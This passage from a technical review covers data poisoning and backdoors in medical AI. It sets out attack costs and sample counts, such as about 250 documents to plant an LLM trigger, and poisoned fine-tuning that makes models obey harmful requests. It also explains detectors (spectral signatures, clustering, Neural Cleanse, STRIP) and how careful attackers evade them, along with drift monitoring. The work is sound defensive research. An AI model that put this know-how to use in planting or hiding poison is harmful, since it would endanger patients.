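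The team then looked for the smallest amount of vaccine misinformation that still had an effect. In a model with 4 billion parameters, trained on about 100 billion tokens, that amount was 0.001% of the training tokens. According to the team, quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, this was a million tokens, or 2,000 articles that cost $5 to generate, and it "led to a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content".

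That wording could mean a rise of 4.8 percentage points or a rise of 4.8% relative to the clean model's rate. A later review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, repeats the figure without clarifying it. The size of the study strongly suggests percentage points. If 10% of the clean model's passages were harmful, a rise to 14.8% would be statistically significant, in a one-sided test at the 5% level, with roughly 250 passages per model. A relative rise, to about 10.5%, would need more than 20,000. The study's reviewers read hundreds of passages by hand, and the team reports a significant effect. The relative reading would be plausible only if most of the clean model's output had been harmful.

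The poisoning did not show up in benchmark scores. The poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on five medical tests: MedQA, PubMedQA, MedMCQA and two medical sections of MMLU, a general exam for language models. These multiple-choice tests cover medicine broadly, so few questions concern any one poisoned topic, and choosing among given answers is a different task from writing advice. Models this small also probably score not far above chance on medical exams, so poisoning could not lower their scores much. A larger model that scored well might show a bigger drop, but a benchmark with hardly any questions about vaccines would still be a poor test for vaccine misinformation.

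Three standard remedies did not significantly reduce the harm. The team told the model to follow evidence-based medicine, supplied it with relevant PubMed abstracts, and fine-tuned a more heavily poisoned version on 16,407 medical questions and answers. The first two results may not apply to commercial chatbots, because the tested models had not been trained to follow instructions. Comparing the models' output with a knowledge graph worked better.

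TechSpot also quotes the team's estimate that a similar attack on LLaMA 2, a model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. The team extrapolated this from a smaller experiment, assuming that 20 times the training text would require 20 times the articles. That assumption is reasonable here because the false articles had no trigger and had to compete with accurate text about vaccines.

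### Two hundred and fifty documents

Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed barely grows with model size, though they planted a different kind of behaviour. Their models wrote normally until a particular phrase appeared in the prompt, then produced gibberish. The team trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to plant the behaviour but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, about a sixth of the smallest effective share in the vaccine experiment.

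The sum over poisoned records predicts this. Plenty of accurate text about vaccines counteracts a false article, whereas almost no clean document contains the trigger phrase. The two studies therefore don't conflict, but their numbers aren't interchangeable. The first roughly applies to an attacker who wants a model to mislead everyone who asks about vaccines, and the second to an attacker who can get the trigger into the prompt.

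In smaller experiments, the team planted other behaviours. One model switched from English to German after the trigger. Two others, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, learned from poisoned fine-tuning examples to comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most. For Llama, increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

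The German backdoor weakened slowly when training continued on clean text. The team leaves open whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive all the later steps that turn a raw model into an assistant.

None of these models takes images as input. The same reasoning about how many poisoned examples a trigger needs should apply to an X-ray classifier, but testing it would mean keeping the number of poisoned images fixed while the training set grows, and Tamang varied the percentage instead. Tamang's results do at least show that the number needed is not always 250. On PneumoniaMNIST, 47 poisoned images gave 98.9% attack success, while on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 everyday photographs, 500 gave 91.7%.

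Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, which taught models to obey harmful requests, come closer to clinical practice, since a hospital adapting a language model to its own notes probably has thousands of examples rather than billions. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* extends this kind of attack to medical tasks, but doesn't settle whether the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant. A slightly wrong dose for one kind of patient would be subtler to plant, and Souly and colleagues say that more complex behaviours might need more data. Such an error would also be much harder to notice than gibberish.

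### How far to trust "100 to 500 samples"

Abtahi generalizes from results like these, claiming that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a health care AI system, typically with a success rate of 60% or more, whatever the size of its training set. The claim is based on 41 studies from 2019 to 2025. Abtahi gave priority to studies that reported reproducible attacks, so failed attacks were unlikely to be counted.

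Much of the support comes from outside medicine. For medical images, Abtahi's table gives 100 to 500 samples and a success rate of 70% to 95%, and cites BadNets, the general attack method that Tamang also followed. It describes the conditions as laboratory benchmarks on versions of CIFAR and ImageNet, both collections of everyday photographs, along with "some medical imaging datasets". The entry for vision transformers, a type of image network that dates from 2020, cites a 2018 paper. The table also refers to more studies in an appendix, so these citations aren't its only support, but the range isn't a measurement on hospital systems. Its lower end isn't a reliable minimum either, because Tamang succeeded with fewer than 50 images and Souly and colleagues failed with 100 documents.

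The detection times are even less well supported. Abtahi estimates that attacks would commonly go unnoticed for 6 to 12 months, gives 6 to 24 months elsewhere in the paper, and allows three to five years for a hypothetical attack on organ allocation. These are expert judgements, and the table of experiments behind them contains no detection times.

All eight attack scenarios are hypothetical too. Abtahi rates confidence as medium for five and low for three. None is rated high, which would mean direct support from studies relevant to health care.

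The paper is more useful for its account of how attackers could get access than for its numbers. It argues, for instance, that building a model in-house doesn't protect a hospital from its own staff, and that an in-house team usually has less security expertise than a large vendor. It also notes that one compromised vendor could affect dozens or hundreds of hospitals, much as attackers reached customers of the software company SolarWinds by altering its updates. That attack involved ordinary software, but hospitals buy pretrained models through the same kind of supply chain.

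### Real incidents

Researchers carried out all the successful attacks described here as experiments or demonstrations. Abtahi, whose argument would have been stronger with a real case, calls the eight scenarios "threat modeling projections, not documented incidents". Neither that paper nor NIST's list of real poisonings includes a confirmed case in a clinical system. PoisonGPT's makers put it on a public site where a hospital could have downloaded it, but they did so as a warning.

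The lack of a named case is less reassuring for poisoning than it would be for ransomware, which victims notice because the attacker demands money. Poisoning can look like ordinary bias unless a hospital has old copies of its data and a reason to check them. Abtahi adds that privacy rules make hospitals wary of searching for suspicious patterns across patients' records, even where the law would allow it.

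Medical misinformation is already online, even without an attacker. TechSpot reports that Alber and colleagues worry about false medical claims that long predate their experiment, and notes that even PubMed holds papers recommending treatments that doctors have since abandoned. A model trained on such text can give the same bad advice as a poisoned one.

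## Screening training data and models for poison

A hospital can search for poison in the training data, the finished model or the model's outputs. If it trained the model itself, it can search all three. If it bought the model, it may have only the model file, or only the outputs if the vendor runs the model on its own servers. The search gets harder as the hospital has less to examine, because a backdoored model gives ordinary answers until someone uses the trigger.

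### Records, access and simple checks

The cheapest defence is to limit who can change the training data and to record every change. A provenance record lists where each image came from, which account added it and when, and any later changes. If the hospital also stores a hash of each file, a short code computed from its contents, it can confirm years later that the file is unchanged. Hashes don't detect changes made before the image arrived. Requiring a second person to approve bulk changes to labels would stop an analyst from making them alone, but it wouldn't stop a technician who mislabels a few images a week. Abtahi notes that hospital archives often lack provenance tracking, so many hospitals would have to start from nothing.

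Duplicate checks work against one common kind of attack. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, copied existing pictures, added a trigger, changed the labels and put the copies into the training set beside the originals. Software can easily find the resulting pairs of nearly identical images with different labels. An attacker who alters images in place, as Tamang did with the pneumonia X-rays, leaves no such pairs, though comparing the images with an old backup would still show the change.

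Counting labels by month and by source can expose a crude attack. Rereading a random sample of images gives a good estimate of ordinary labelling error but is a poor way to find rare poison. If 250 images in a million are poisoned, a sample of 1,000 has only a 22% chance of containing any.

### Spectral signatures

A trigger that is hard to notice in an image can be conspicuous in the image's representation, because training amplifies whatever predicts the label. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this into a method for cleaning data:

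1. Train a network on all the data, poison included. Take every training image with one label, such as "no finding", and save its representation rᵢ from one of the last layers.
2. Centre the representations by subtracting their average, r̄, from each.
3. Find the direction v along which the centred representations vary most. This is the leading singular vector of the matrix that has one centred representation per row.
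4. Score each image by its squared projection onto that direction, ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)².
5. Remove the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned images the defender expects. Do the same for every other label, then retrain from scratch.

The method works when poisoned images are numerous enough, or different enough from clean ones, to determine the direction v. If a share ε of the images with one label is poisoned, and the average poisoned representation lies a distance Δ from the average clean one, the poison adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line between the two averages. Suppose clean images have a variance of 1 in every direction and Δ is 10. Poison that makes up 5% of the class then adds 4.75, so v points towards it. Poison that makes up 0.05% adds only about 0.05, and v will probably reflect an ordinary difference between patients instead.

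Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the poisoned and clean groups if Δ² is at least 6σ²/ε, where Δ is the distance between the groups' means, σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group, and ε is the fraction of examples that are poisoned. The required distance is about 11σ at 5% poison and about 110σ at 0.05%, which is 250 images in a class of 500,000. The method can succeed at smaller distances than the proof requires, but rare poison must still be much farther from the clean data than common poison.

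The original tests used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 images for each of ten labels, and added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one label. The method usually removed nearly all of them. In the worst of the main runs, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained, but the retrained model misclassified only 2.0% of images with the trigger, compared with 1.2% for a model trained on clean data. The same calculation on raw pixels did not find the poison, so the method depends on the learned representation.

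The method also discards clean images. Removing 375 images from each of ten labels means losing 3,750 to get rid of 250 poisoned ones. In a hospital's data, the images with the highest scores might show children, patients with rare diseases or patients scanned on an old machine. Patients under 20 are so rare in MIMIC-CXR that a cut of about 7% could remove most of them, and so bias the dataset, if their X-rays scored high enough. Tran and colleagues tested a mixed class by merging cats and dogs into "pets", and the method still removed all the poison from it, but two large groups of animals are an easier case than a small group of patients.

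### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues start from the same representations but look for two groups instead of one direction. Their method takes the last hidden layer's output for every image with a given label, reduces it to a few dimensions, and uses the k-means algorithm to divide the points into two clusters. In a poisoned class, one cluster should contain the images that the network classifies by their content, and the other those it classifies by the trigger.

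K-means always returns two clusters, even for clean data, so the method needs a further check. Chen and colleagues propose three:

- **Relative size.** Clean classes tended to split roughly in half, while poison formed a small cluster.
- **Silhouette score.** This measures how well two clusters fit the data. In their experiments, a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 separated clean classes from poisoned ones.
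- **Reclassification.** The defender trains a new model without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify the images in that cluster. If the new model calls most of the "no finding" images pneumonia, their labels are probably false.

Reclassification requires an extra round of training, but it shows the defender what the labels should have been. It would also flag accidental labelling errors, such as those made by software that misreads a phrase in radiologists' reports. It would probably miss a clean-label attack, because the labels are correct and the new model's predictions would match them.

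### How the two methods fare in recent tests

Tamang tested both methods on the poisoned pneumonia X-rays and on CIFAR-10. The AUROC in the table measures how well the spectral score ranks poisoned images above clean ones.

| Dataset and share poisoned | Spectral signatures, AUROC | Activation clustering, share of poison found |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia X-rays, 1% | 0.986 | 99.6% |
| Pneumonia X-rays, 5% | 0.940 | 99.8% |
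| Pneumonia X-rays, 10% | 0.894 | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 0.934 | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 0.811 | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 0.545 | 0% |

Detection collapses in the last row because poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10 moves 5,000 images into a class that had 5,000, so half of the class is poisoned. Tamang's version of clustering flags the smaller cluster only if it holds at most 35% of the class, and here it held about half. The spectral score fails because the clean and poisoned images are now equally far from the class average. This failure is a minor concern for hospitals, since anyone counting labels would notice that a class had doubled in size.

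False alarms on clean data are more of a concern. Clustering flagged none of the 4,708 clean X-rays in any of five runs, but on clean CIFAR-10 it flagged 1,731 images in one run, 1,499 in another, and none in the other three. Tamang also tried flagging an image only when both methods agreed. In the one run examined in detail, this lowered the share of poison found from 100% to 61.7% without improving precision, which was already 100%.

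All of these attacks used a bright square, the easiest kind of trigger to find. *RPP* (2026), which proposes another detector, compares older methods on a wider range of attacks. The table gives the share of poisoned images each method found, followed by the share of clean images it wrongly flagged.

| Attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets: a small patch with a false label | 93.1% / 5.6% | 97.8% / 2.8% |
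| Adap-Patch: a patch attack designed to evade such detectors | 85.9% / 6.7% | 91.7% / 6.6% |
| WaNet: a slight warping of the whole image | 59.6% / 8.8% | 23.1% / 10.6% |
| Narcissus: a faint pattern on correctly labelled images | 12.1% / 8.5% | 9.3% / 26.7% |

Both methods worked fairly well against an attacker who had planned for them but were nearly useless against Narcissus. Clustering flagged clean images almost three times as often as poisoned ones. Another detector in the comparison, ASSET, found 92.1% of the Narcissus images but only 52.9% of those from Sleeper Agent, a different attack with correct labels. A hospital doesn't know which attack it faces, so it can't choose the detector that works best against that attack.

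Published results probably overstate how well such defences work. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Almost none had been tested against an attacker who knew the defence. When the team re-tested some of them on harder datasets and attacks, performance dropped substantially. Fewer than 5% of the defences work before training, when a hospital can still keep poison out, or combine several stages.

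Outlier tests can be fast enough for very large datasets. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) compares each image's surroundings in the model's representation space with those of its neighbours. It reports near-perfect detection on more than two million captioned images in 15 minutes on four high-end graphics processors. It also found apparently unintentional backdoors in web data.

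Accidental triggers can also go unnoticed. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* applied activation clustering to models with natural backdoors and could not distinguish clean image sets from sets that included images with the trigger, and some of the clean sets looked more suspicious. A hospital's left-right marker might therefore raise an alarm or escape detection.

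### Searching for 250 images in a million

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when poison is rare. Abtahi's hypothetical training set has 1,000,000 images, of which 250 are poisoned. A detector with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate would correctly flag about 237 poisoned images and wrongly flag about 9,998 clean ones. Only 2.3% of the 10,235 flagged images would be poisoned. A radiologist who spent a minute on each flagged image would need about 170 hours to review them all.

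Those assumptions are optimistic. At the rates *RPP* reports for spectral signatures against BadNets, the easiest attack in the table, the detector would flag about 56,000 images, and 0.4% of them would be poisoned.

Provenance records make the search manageable. Suppose all the poison came from one account that supplied 5,000 images.

| | All 1,000,000 images | The account's 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|
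| Poisoned images | 250 | 250 |
| Poisoned images flagged | about 237 | about 237 |
| Clean images flagged | about 9,998 | about 48 |
| Share of flagged images that are poisoned | 2.3% | 83% |

The hospital can find the account without suspecting it in advance by sorting the flagged images by account, scanner and date of upload. An ordinary account with 5,000 images should have about 50 flags, and this one has 285. An unusual scanner might also cause an account to have many flags, so the next step is to compare the account's images and labels with an old backup.

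An attacker who controls many accounts can evade this check. If the 250 images are spread evenly over 100 accounts with 10,000 images each, every account has about 102 flags instead of 100, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

The detector also misses about 13 of the 250 poisoned images. That may be too few for a trigger attack to work, since the retrained model in Tran and colleagues' worst run behaved almost normally with 57 poisoned images left in its training data. But nobody has established how many can safely remain in a set of hospital X-rays.

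### When the hospital has only the model

Without the training data, a defender can try to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse, the best-known method, assumes that a backdoor provides a shortcut to one label. As *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes it, an optimization algorithm searches, for each label, for the smallest change that makes the model assign that label to images of every other kind. If one label needs a far smaller change than the rest, that change is probably the trigger. The test for "far smaller" is an anomaly index:

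anomaly index = |smallest size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. If the median size is 100 pixels, the MAD is 10 and one label needs 20 pixels, that label's index is 80 / (1.48 × 10), or about 5.4. An index above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor.

*Towards A Critical Evaluation* says that a model above this threshold is more than 95% likely to have a backdoor, but the threshold doesn't support that claim. If the sizes in clean models followed a bell curve, a given label would fall outside two standard deviations about 5% of the time, which is the false-alarm rate for a single label. The probability that a flagged model has a backdoor also depends on how common backdoored models are, just as positive predictive value depends on prevalence.

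The index can't work for a classifier with two labels, such as "pneumonia" and "no finding". The median of two sizes lies midway between them, so both are the same distance from it, and that distance is also the MAD. The index is therefore always 1 / 1.4826, or 0.67, whether or not the model is poisoned. A defender could instead compare the sizes with those from other pneumonia classifiers known to be clean, if any are available.

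Neural Cleanse also makes mistakes on models with more labels. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that the method can find a highly effective "trigger" for any class, including clean ones. On CIFAR-10, the pattern it reconstructed for "airplane" looked like an airplane. The method's search can also get stuck and miss the small patches it was designed to find. On a chest X-ray model, it might reconstruct the left-right marker of a hospital with many sick patients, which would be worth knowing but would not be evidence of an attack.

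Input perturbation tests each incoming image rather than the whole model. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, rely on the fact that a strong trigger overrides everything else in the picture. Their method blends the incoming image with many others, one at a time, and runs each blend through the model. For a clean image of the digit 8, the predictions vary with the digit blended into it. If the 8 carries a trigger for "7", the model keeps answering 7. The method measures this variation by the entropy of the predicted probabilities,

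H = −Σ p log₂ p

summed over the labels and averaged over the blends. It flags the image if H is below a threshold, which the defender sets using clean images.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on digits, everyday photographs and traffic signs. With the threshold set to reject 1% of clean images, it missed fewer than 1% of images with triggers. Chest X-rays may be harder because they look broadly alike and a large pneumonia could stay visible in every blend, which would keep the prediction constant even without a trigger. The method is designed to detect triggers that work on any image, but an attacker can train one that works only on images of a particular class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that such backdoors are stealthier.

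False alarms would also be a practical problem. At a 1% false-rejection rate, a department that takes 300 X-rays a day would get about three false alarms a day, perhaps for years without an attack. In the *RPP* comparison, a later method called SCALE-UP, which brightens images instead of blending them, found every BadNets image but wrongly flagged 19.3% of clean ones.

None of these methods suits an attack that only flips labels for one group of patients, because there is no separate trigger to reconstruct. A better test is to measure the model's sensitivity for each group on independently labelled patients.

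### Checking a language model's claims

People outside the vendor can check a language model's output against medical knowledge without seeing its training data. Alber and colleagues did this with models they had poisoned with false articles, using a procedure described in the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. GPT-4 first extracts each medical claim from a passage as a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as "aspirin / may treat / headache". A smaller language model then matches each part to the nearest term in a knowledge graph of 21,706 concepts and 416,302 relations, compiled by software from PubMed. If the graph doesn't contain the triplet, the claim counts as potentially harmful.

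The graph contains almost no negative statements, so the algorithm handles them separately. It matches "Aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" to "aspirin / may treat / hemorrhagic stroke", which is absent from the graph. It then detects the "not" and reverses the result, so the sentence correctly passes.

The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of these two figures, was 85.7%. Together with the reported accuracy of 78.1%, these figures imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the check flagged about 56% of the harmless ones, which is its false-alarm rate. At that rate, if only 5% of a model's passages were harmful, about 8% of the flagged passages would be harmful. The supplement also lists results for a manual variant, which imply a false-alarm rate nearer 22%, so the true rate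 is uncertain.

Most of the errors seem to come from interpreting prose and from gaps in the graph, not from the lookup. The F1 score was 99.3% when the team tested triplets taken directly from the graph, along with scrambled false versions. The team also tried UMLS, a respected US government collection of medical vocabularies, but it captured only about 11% of true, harmless relations. For example, it had no path from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it.

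New medical facts cause false alarms for the same reason. If a regulator approves a drug this month, a correct statement about it has no match until someone updates the graph. Missing bad advice is more dangerous, and this happens when the graph still lists a treatment that doctors have abandoned. A relation such as "may treat" also doesn't specify a dose, so a recommendation of ten times the right amount could pass. A hospital would do better to mark unmatched claims as unverified and send the risky ones to a pharmacist or doctor than to treat them all as false. Updates need review as well, because a fake paper can poison the graph itself.

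### Comparing models with one another

Another way to check outputs is to run several models on the same patients and investigate any disagreements. Abtahi proposes a system called MEDLEY, short for Medical Ensemble Diagnostic system with Leveraged Diversity, that does this. For radiology, it would compare the current model with its two previous versions and with models from other vendors. Staff would first measure the normal rate of disagreement, then look for unusual patterns, such as a sudden rise for one group of patients.

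Comparing two models' outputs could plausibly detect an attack on a whole group of patients. If the models normally disagree on 4% of X-rays, 100 X-rays of older women should produce about four disagreements, so twenty would stand out. The comparison would probably not help with a trigger that an attacker uses on one patient a month, because that adds only one disagreement to hundreds of ordinary ones.

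Abtahi argues that models with different designs and data sources are unlikely to share a weakness. Different data sources matter more than different designs, because linear models, random forests and neural networks have all learned the same backdoor from the same poisoned data. Comparing versions of a model helps only if an older version predates the poison. A new scanner could make the models disagree even without poison.

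MEDLEY is still a proposal. Abtahi labels every configuration "unvalidated" and says nobody has assessed the computing costs or clinical feasibility. Nobody has measured its false-alarm rates either, so a hospital has no basis yet for relying on it.

### Screening updates from other hospitals

In federated learning, plain averaging lets one extreme update dominate, so robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of outliers. One rule is to take the median of the hospitals' proposed changes to each parameter. For example, if four hospitals propose changes of 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 to one parameter, the median will stay between 0.10 and 0.11 whatever value a fifth hospital proposes.

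| Fifth hospital | Its proposed change | Average of all five | Median of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude attacker | 5.00 | 1.08 | 0.11 |
| Careful attacker | 0.05 | 0.094 | 0.10 |
| Honest children's hospital | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

The median stops the crude attacker, but the careful attacker stays close to the others and shifts the median slightly from the 0.105 that the four honest hospitals would have produced alone. Small shifts across millions of parameters and many rounds could plant a backdoor. Abtahi warns that attackers can calibrate their updates this way and calls robust aggregation inadequate against sophisticated strategies, yet also lists it as the primary defence for federated learning. Robust aggregation is a reasonable minimum, since a plain average doesn't protect against even the crude attack.

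The last row shows a drawback of this protection. A children's hospital has different patients, so the changes that would improve the model for them differ from those that other hospitals need. Taking the median discards its update along with the crude attacker's, and the shared model stays poor at reading children's X-rays. The server cannot tell from the parameter changes alone whether a hospital is unusual or dishonest.

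Each hospital can test the proposed model on its own patients and report the results without sharing records. If an update improves predictions for children at several hospitals without making them worse for anyone else, it is probably legitimate, though these tests would not reveal a backdoor. Each hospital can also run spectral signatures or clustering on its own images before training, but a dishonest hospital could skip the check or lie about the result.

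### Whether privacy law prevents screening

Abtahi argues that privacy law makes poisoning harder to find, because detection may require comparing many patients' records. The US health privacy law, HIPAA, and the EU's data protection law, GDPR, both restrict such comparisons. In Abtahi's view, a hospital needs evidence of an attack to justify comparing the records, but can get that evidence only by comparing them.

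The laws are less restrictive than this suggests. As Abtahi acknowledges, HIPAA allows hospitals to use patient data for their own operations, and for research under conditions such as ethics approval or the removal of identifying details. GDPR allows processing for legitimate security interests. Abtahi ultimately describes the difficulties as "substantive operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers", which is a weaker claim than calling them a paradox.

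How much the law hinders screening depends on the method. A hospital that may lawfully train a model on its X-rays already processes every image, and the spectral signatures method adds only a calculation on the model's representations of them. The calculation does not require patients' names, and leaving an image out of the training set does not change that patient's care. This screening is therefore probably legal wherever the training is, although a hospital should ask its lawyers.

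The argument is stronger for attacks that span several institutions. Detecting Abtahi's hypothetical fake patients would mean linking the visits of identifiable people, possibly across hospitals, and deciding that some of them looked suspicious. That could lead to discrimination against real patients with unusual histories. Federated learning also exists partly so that hospitals don't have to share their records with one another. Abtahi does not measure how much hospitals' wariness of such searches delays the discovery of an attack. A hospital can avoid part of the problem by agreeing on who may examine which records, and for what purpose, before it suspects anyone.

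## Detecting shift without outcome labels

A label-free monitor checks for shift after deployment without waiting for outcomes. Screening can find faults in the training data, but it cannot show whether later patients will still resemble the patients in that data. The monitor compares the inputs or the model's outputs in a recent sample, the monitoring window, with those in an earlier sample taken as normal, the reference window. Whoever sets it up has to choose which inputs or outputs to compare, how long the windows are, which statistical test to use, how large a difference triggers an alarm, and who receives the alarm.

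### What to watch

The simplest method is to monitor each raw input, such as each blood test in a health record. When an alarm goes off, staff can see which input changed, which helps them find the cause. This works badly for images, because a picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 262,144 values and a single pixel carries little information on its own. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) add in *Failing Loudly* that standard tests for comparing many variables at once lose power as the number of variables grows.

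A monitor can instead track each image's representation, the list of numbers a neural network computes from the image. The network may be the deployed model or a separate one trained to compress images. Principal component analysis can shorten the list by keeping only the combinations of numbers that vary most between patients.

A model's outputs summarize each patient as a few probabilities. Monitoring them for shift requires no second model and is possible even when a vendor doesn't reveal the model's internal representation. Rabanser and colleagues compared several ways of summarizing inputs, using small pictures of digits and everyday objects with simulated shifts such as added noise and missing classes. Statistical tests on the outputs of an already trained classifier worked best overall.

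Every summary discards information. For example, a model can give many different images the same probabilities, so the images can change while the distribution of its outputs stays the same. Rabanser and colleagues think such a change is very unlikely to happen by accident, but they do not offer their method as a defence against an attacker.

### Reference and monitoring windows

A longer monitoring window contains more patients, so a test can detect smaller shifts. But it also delays the alarm, and it can hide a brief change among weeks of ordinary data. The number of patients limits how short the window can be. A department that takes 300 X-rays a day collects 4,000 in about two weeks, while one that takes 20 a day needs more than six months.

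The reference window can stay fixed or move forward in time. A fixed reference, such as the data used to validate the model, lets slow changes accumulate until they are large enough to detect, but one that contains only summer patients will produce an alarm every winter. A moving reference adapts to the seasons, but it can also adapt to a slow decline and so miss it. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, compared X-rays from two 30-day periods, separated by 30 days to make it less likely that the same patient appeared in both samples.

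Neither kind of reference helps detect a fault that was there from the start. If an oximeter has always read too high for some patients, its readings look normal in both windows.

### How the tests work

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares one variable at a time. For every possible value z, it takes the share of patients at or below z in each window, and it reports the largest gap between the two shares:

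D = max over z of |F_ref(z) − F_mon(z)|

Suppose 40% of the reference patients are 60 or younger, compared with 52% of the recent ones. The gap at age 60 is 0.12, so D is at least 0.12. With 500 patients in each window, chance alone produces a D above 0.086 about 5% of the time, so this gap would raise an alarm at the 5% level. With 100 patients in each window, the cutoff is about 0.19, and a gap of 0.12 would not be enough to raise an alarm.

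A test that checks each variable separately misses changes in the relationships between variables. For example, if a software fault swaps laboratory results between patients, each variable keeps the same distribution even though the records are wrong.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records or representations. It relies on a kernel, a function that measures how similar two patients are. A common choice is

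k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ)

which equals 1 for identical patients and approaches 0 as they become more different. The value of σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and Rabanser and colleagues use the median distance between patients in the pooled sample. The statistic is then

MMD² = (average k within the reference window) + (average k within the monitoring window) − 2 × (average k between the windows)

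where the averages within a window leave out each patient's similarity to themselves. If reference patients have an average similarity of 0.60 to one another, recent patients 0.58, and pairs from different windows 0.55, then MMD² is 0.60 + 0.58 − 1.10, or 0.08. With this kernel, the true value is zero only when the two distributions are identical, as *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) explains. Given enough patients, the test can therefore detect any shift in the numbers it receives, including the mismatched laboratory results.

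Whether an MMD² of 0.08 is large depends on the data, so the monitor uses a permutation test. It pools the records from both windows, shuffles them into two random groups of the original sizes, and recalculates MMD². Repeating this 999 times shows how large MMD² gets by chance. If 12 of the shuffled values are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (12 + 1) / (999 + 1), or 0.013, which is below 0.05, so the monitor raises an alarm. The test assumes that all records are interchangeable, which is not true if one patient had ten X-rays in a week, so it is safer to use one image per patient.

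A classifier two-sample test turns the comparison into a prediction task. The monitor labels reference patients 0 and recent patients 1, trains a classifier on half of each group, and tests it on the other half. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess. With 400 held-out patients, guessing would get 200 right on average, and a result as far from 200 as 225 would occur less than 2% of the time. The method has two drawbacks, according to *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022). Patients used for training cannot also be used for the test, and counting right and wrong answers discards information about how confident the classifier was. Comparing the classifier's average score in the two groups avoids the second problem.

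Black-box shift estimation uses only the deployed model's predictions. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, start from the fact that under label shift a patient with pneumonia looks the same as before, so the model's sensitivity and specificity do not change. For a model with two labels, the share of patients it flags is then

flagged share = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

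where π is the current prevalence. Solving for π gives

π = (flagged share − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The X-ray classifier with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 17% of patients when prevalence is 10%. If the flagged share drops to 11.4%, the formula gives an estimated prevalence of (0.114 − 0.10) / 0.70, or 2%, without any new labels. The model doesn't have to be accurate or well calibrated, but its predictions must depend on the disease. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the model is no better than chance and the formula divides by zero.

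The estimate is wrong if the change isn't label shift. Suppose prevalence stays at 10%, but a new scanner lowers specificity to 84%. The model now flags 22.4% of patients, and the formula returns a prevalence of 18%. It is still useful to detect that the outputs have changed, which is called black-box shift detection. Attributing the change to prevalence requires other evidence, such as laboratory counts of confirmed infections.

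| Test | Shifts it is suited to | Shifts it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on each input | A change in one input, such as a new assay | A change only in how inputs go together |
| MMD on records or representations | Changes spread over many inputs | Small shifts in small windows; anything the representation leaves out |
| Classifier two-sample test | Subtle visual patterns | Patterns that its network cannot learn from the images available |
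| Black-box shift detection | Label shift, and other shifts that alter predictions | Shifts that leave the distribution of predictions unchanged |

None of the four tests can detect pure concept drift, because it changes neither the inputs nor the predictions. Dolin and colleagues therefore define their test for concept drift on inputs and outcomes together, so it requires labels. Label-free monitors can help when concept drift comes with other changes, as it did when COVID-19 patients filled hospitals, but they detect only those other changes.

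### The false-alarm problem

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) monitored a model with 91 inputs. Suppose a hospital ran a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each input every day and raised an alarm whenever the p-value fell below 0.05. Even if the distribution of the inputs never changed, it should expect about 1,660 false alarms a year (91 × 365 × 0.05), or four or five a day. If the inputs were independent, 99% of days would have at least one false alarm.

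The Bonferroni correction divides the cutoff by the number of tests. The table shows its effect and the gap D that a single input would need to reach if each window held 500 patients.

| Correction | Cutoff for each test | Expected false alarms | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | About 1,660 a year | 0.086 |
| For 91 inputs | 0.00055 | About 18 a year | 0.128 |
| For 91 inputs and 365 days | 0.0000015 | One in 20 years | 0.168 |

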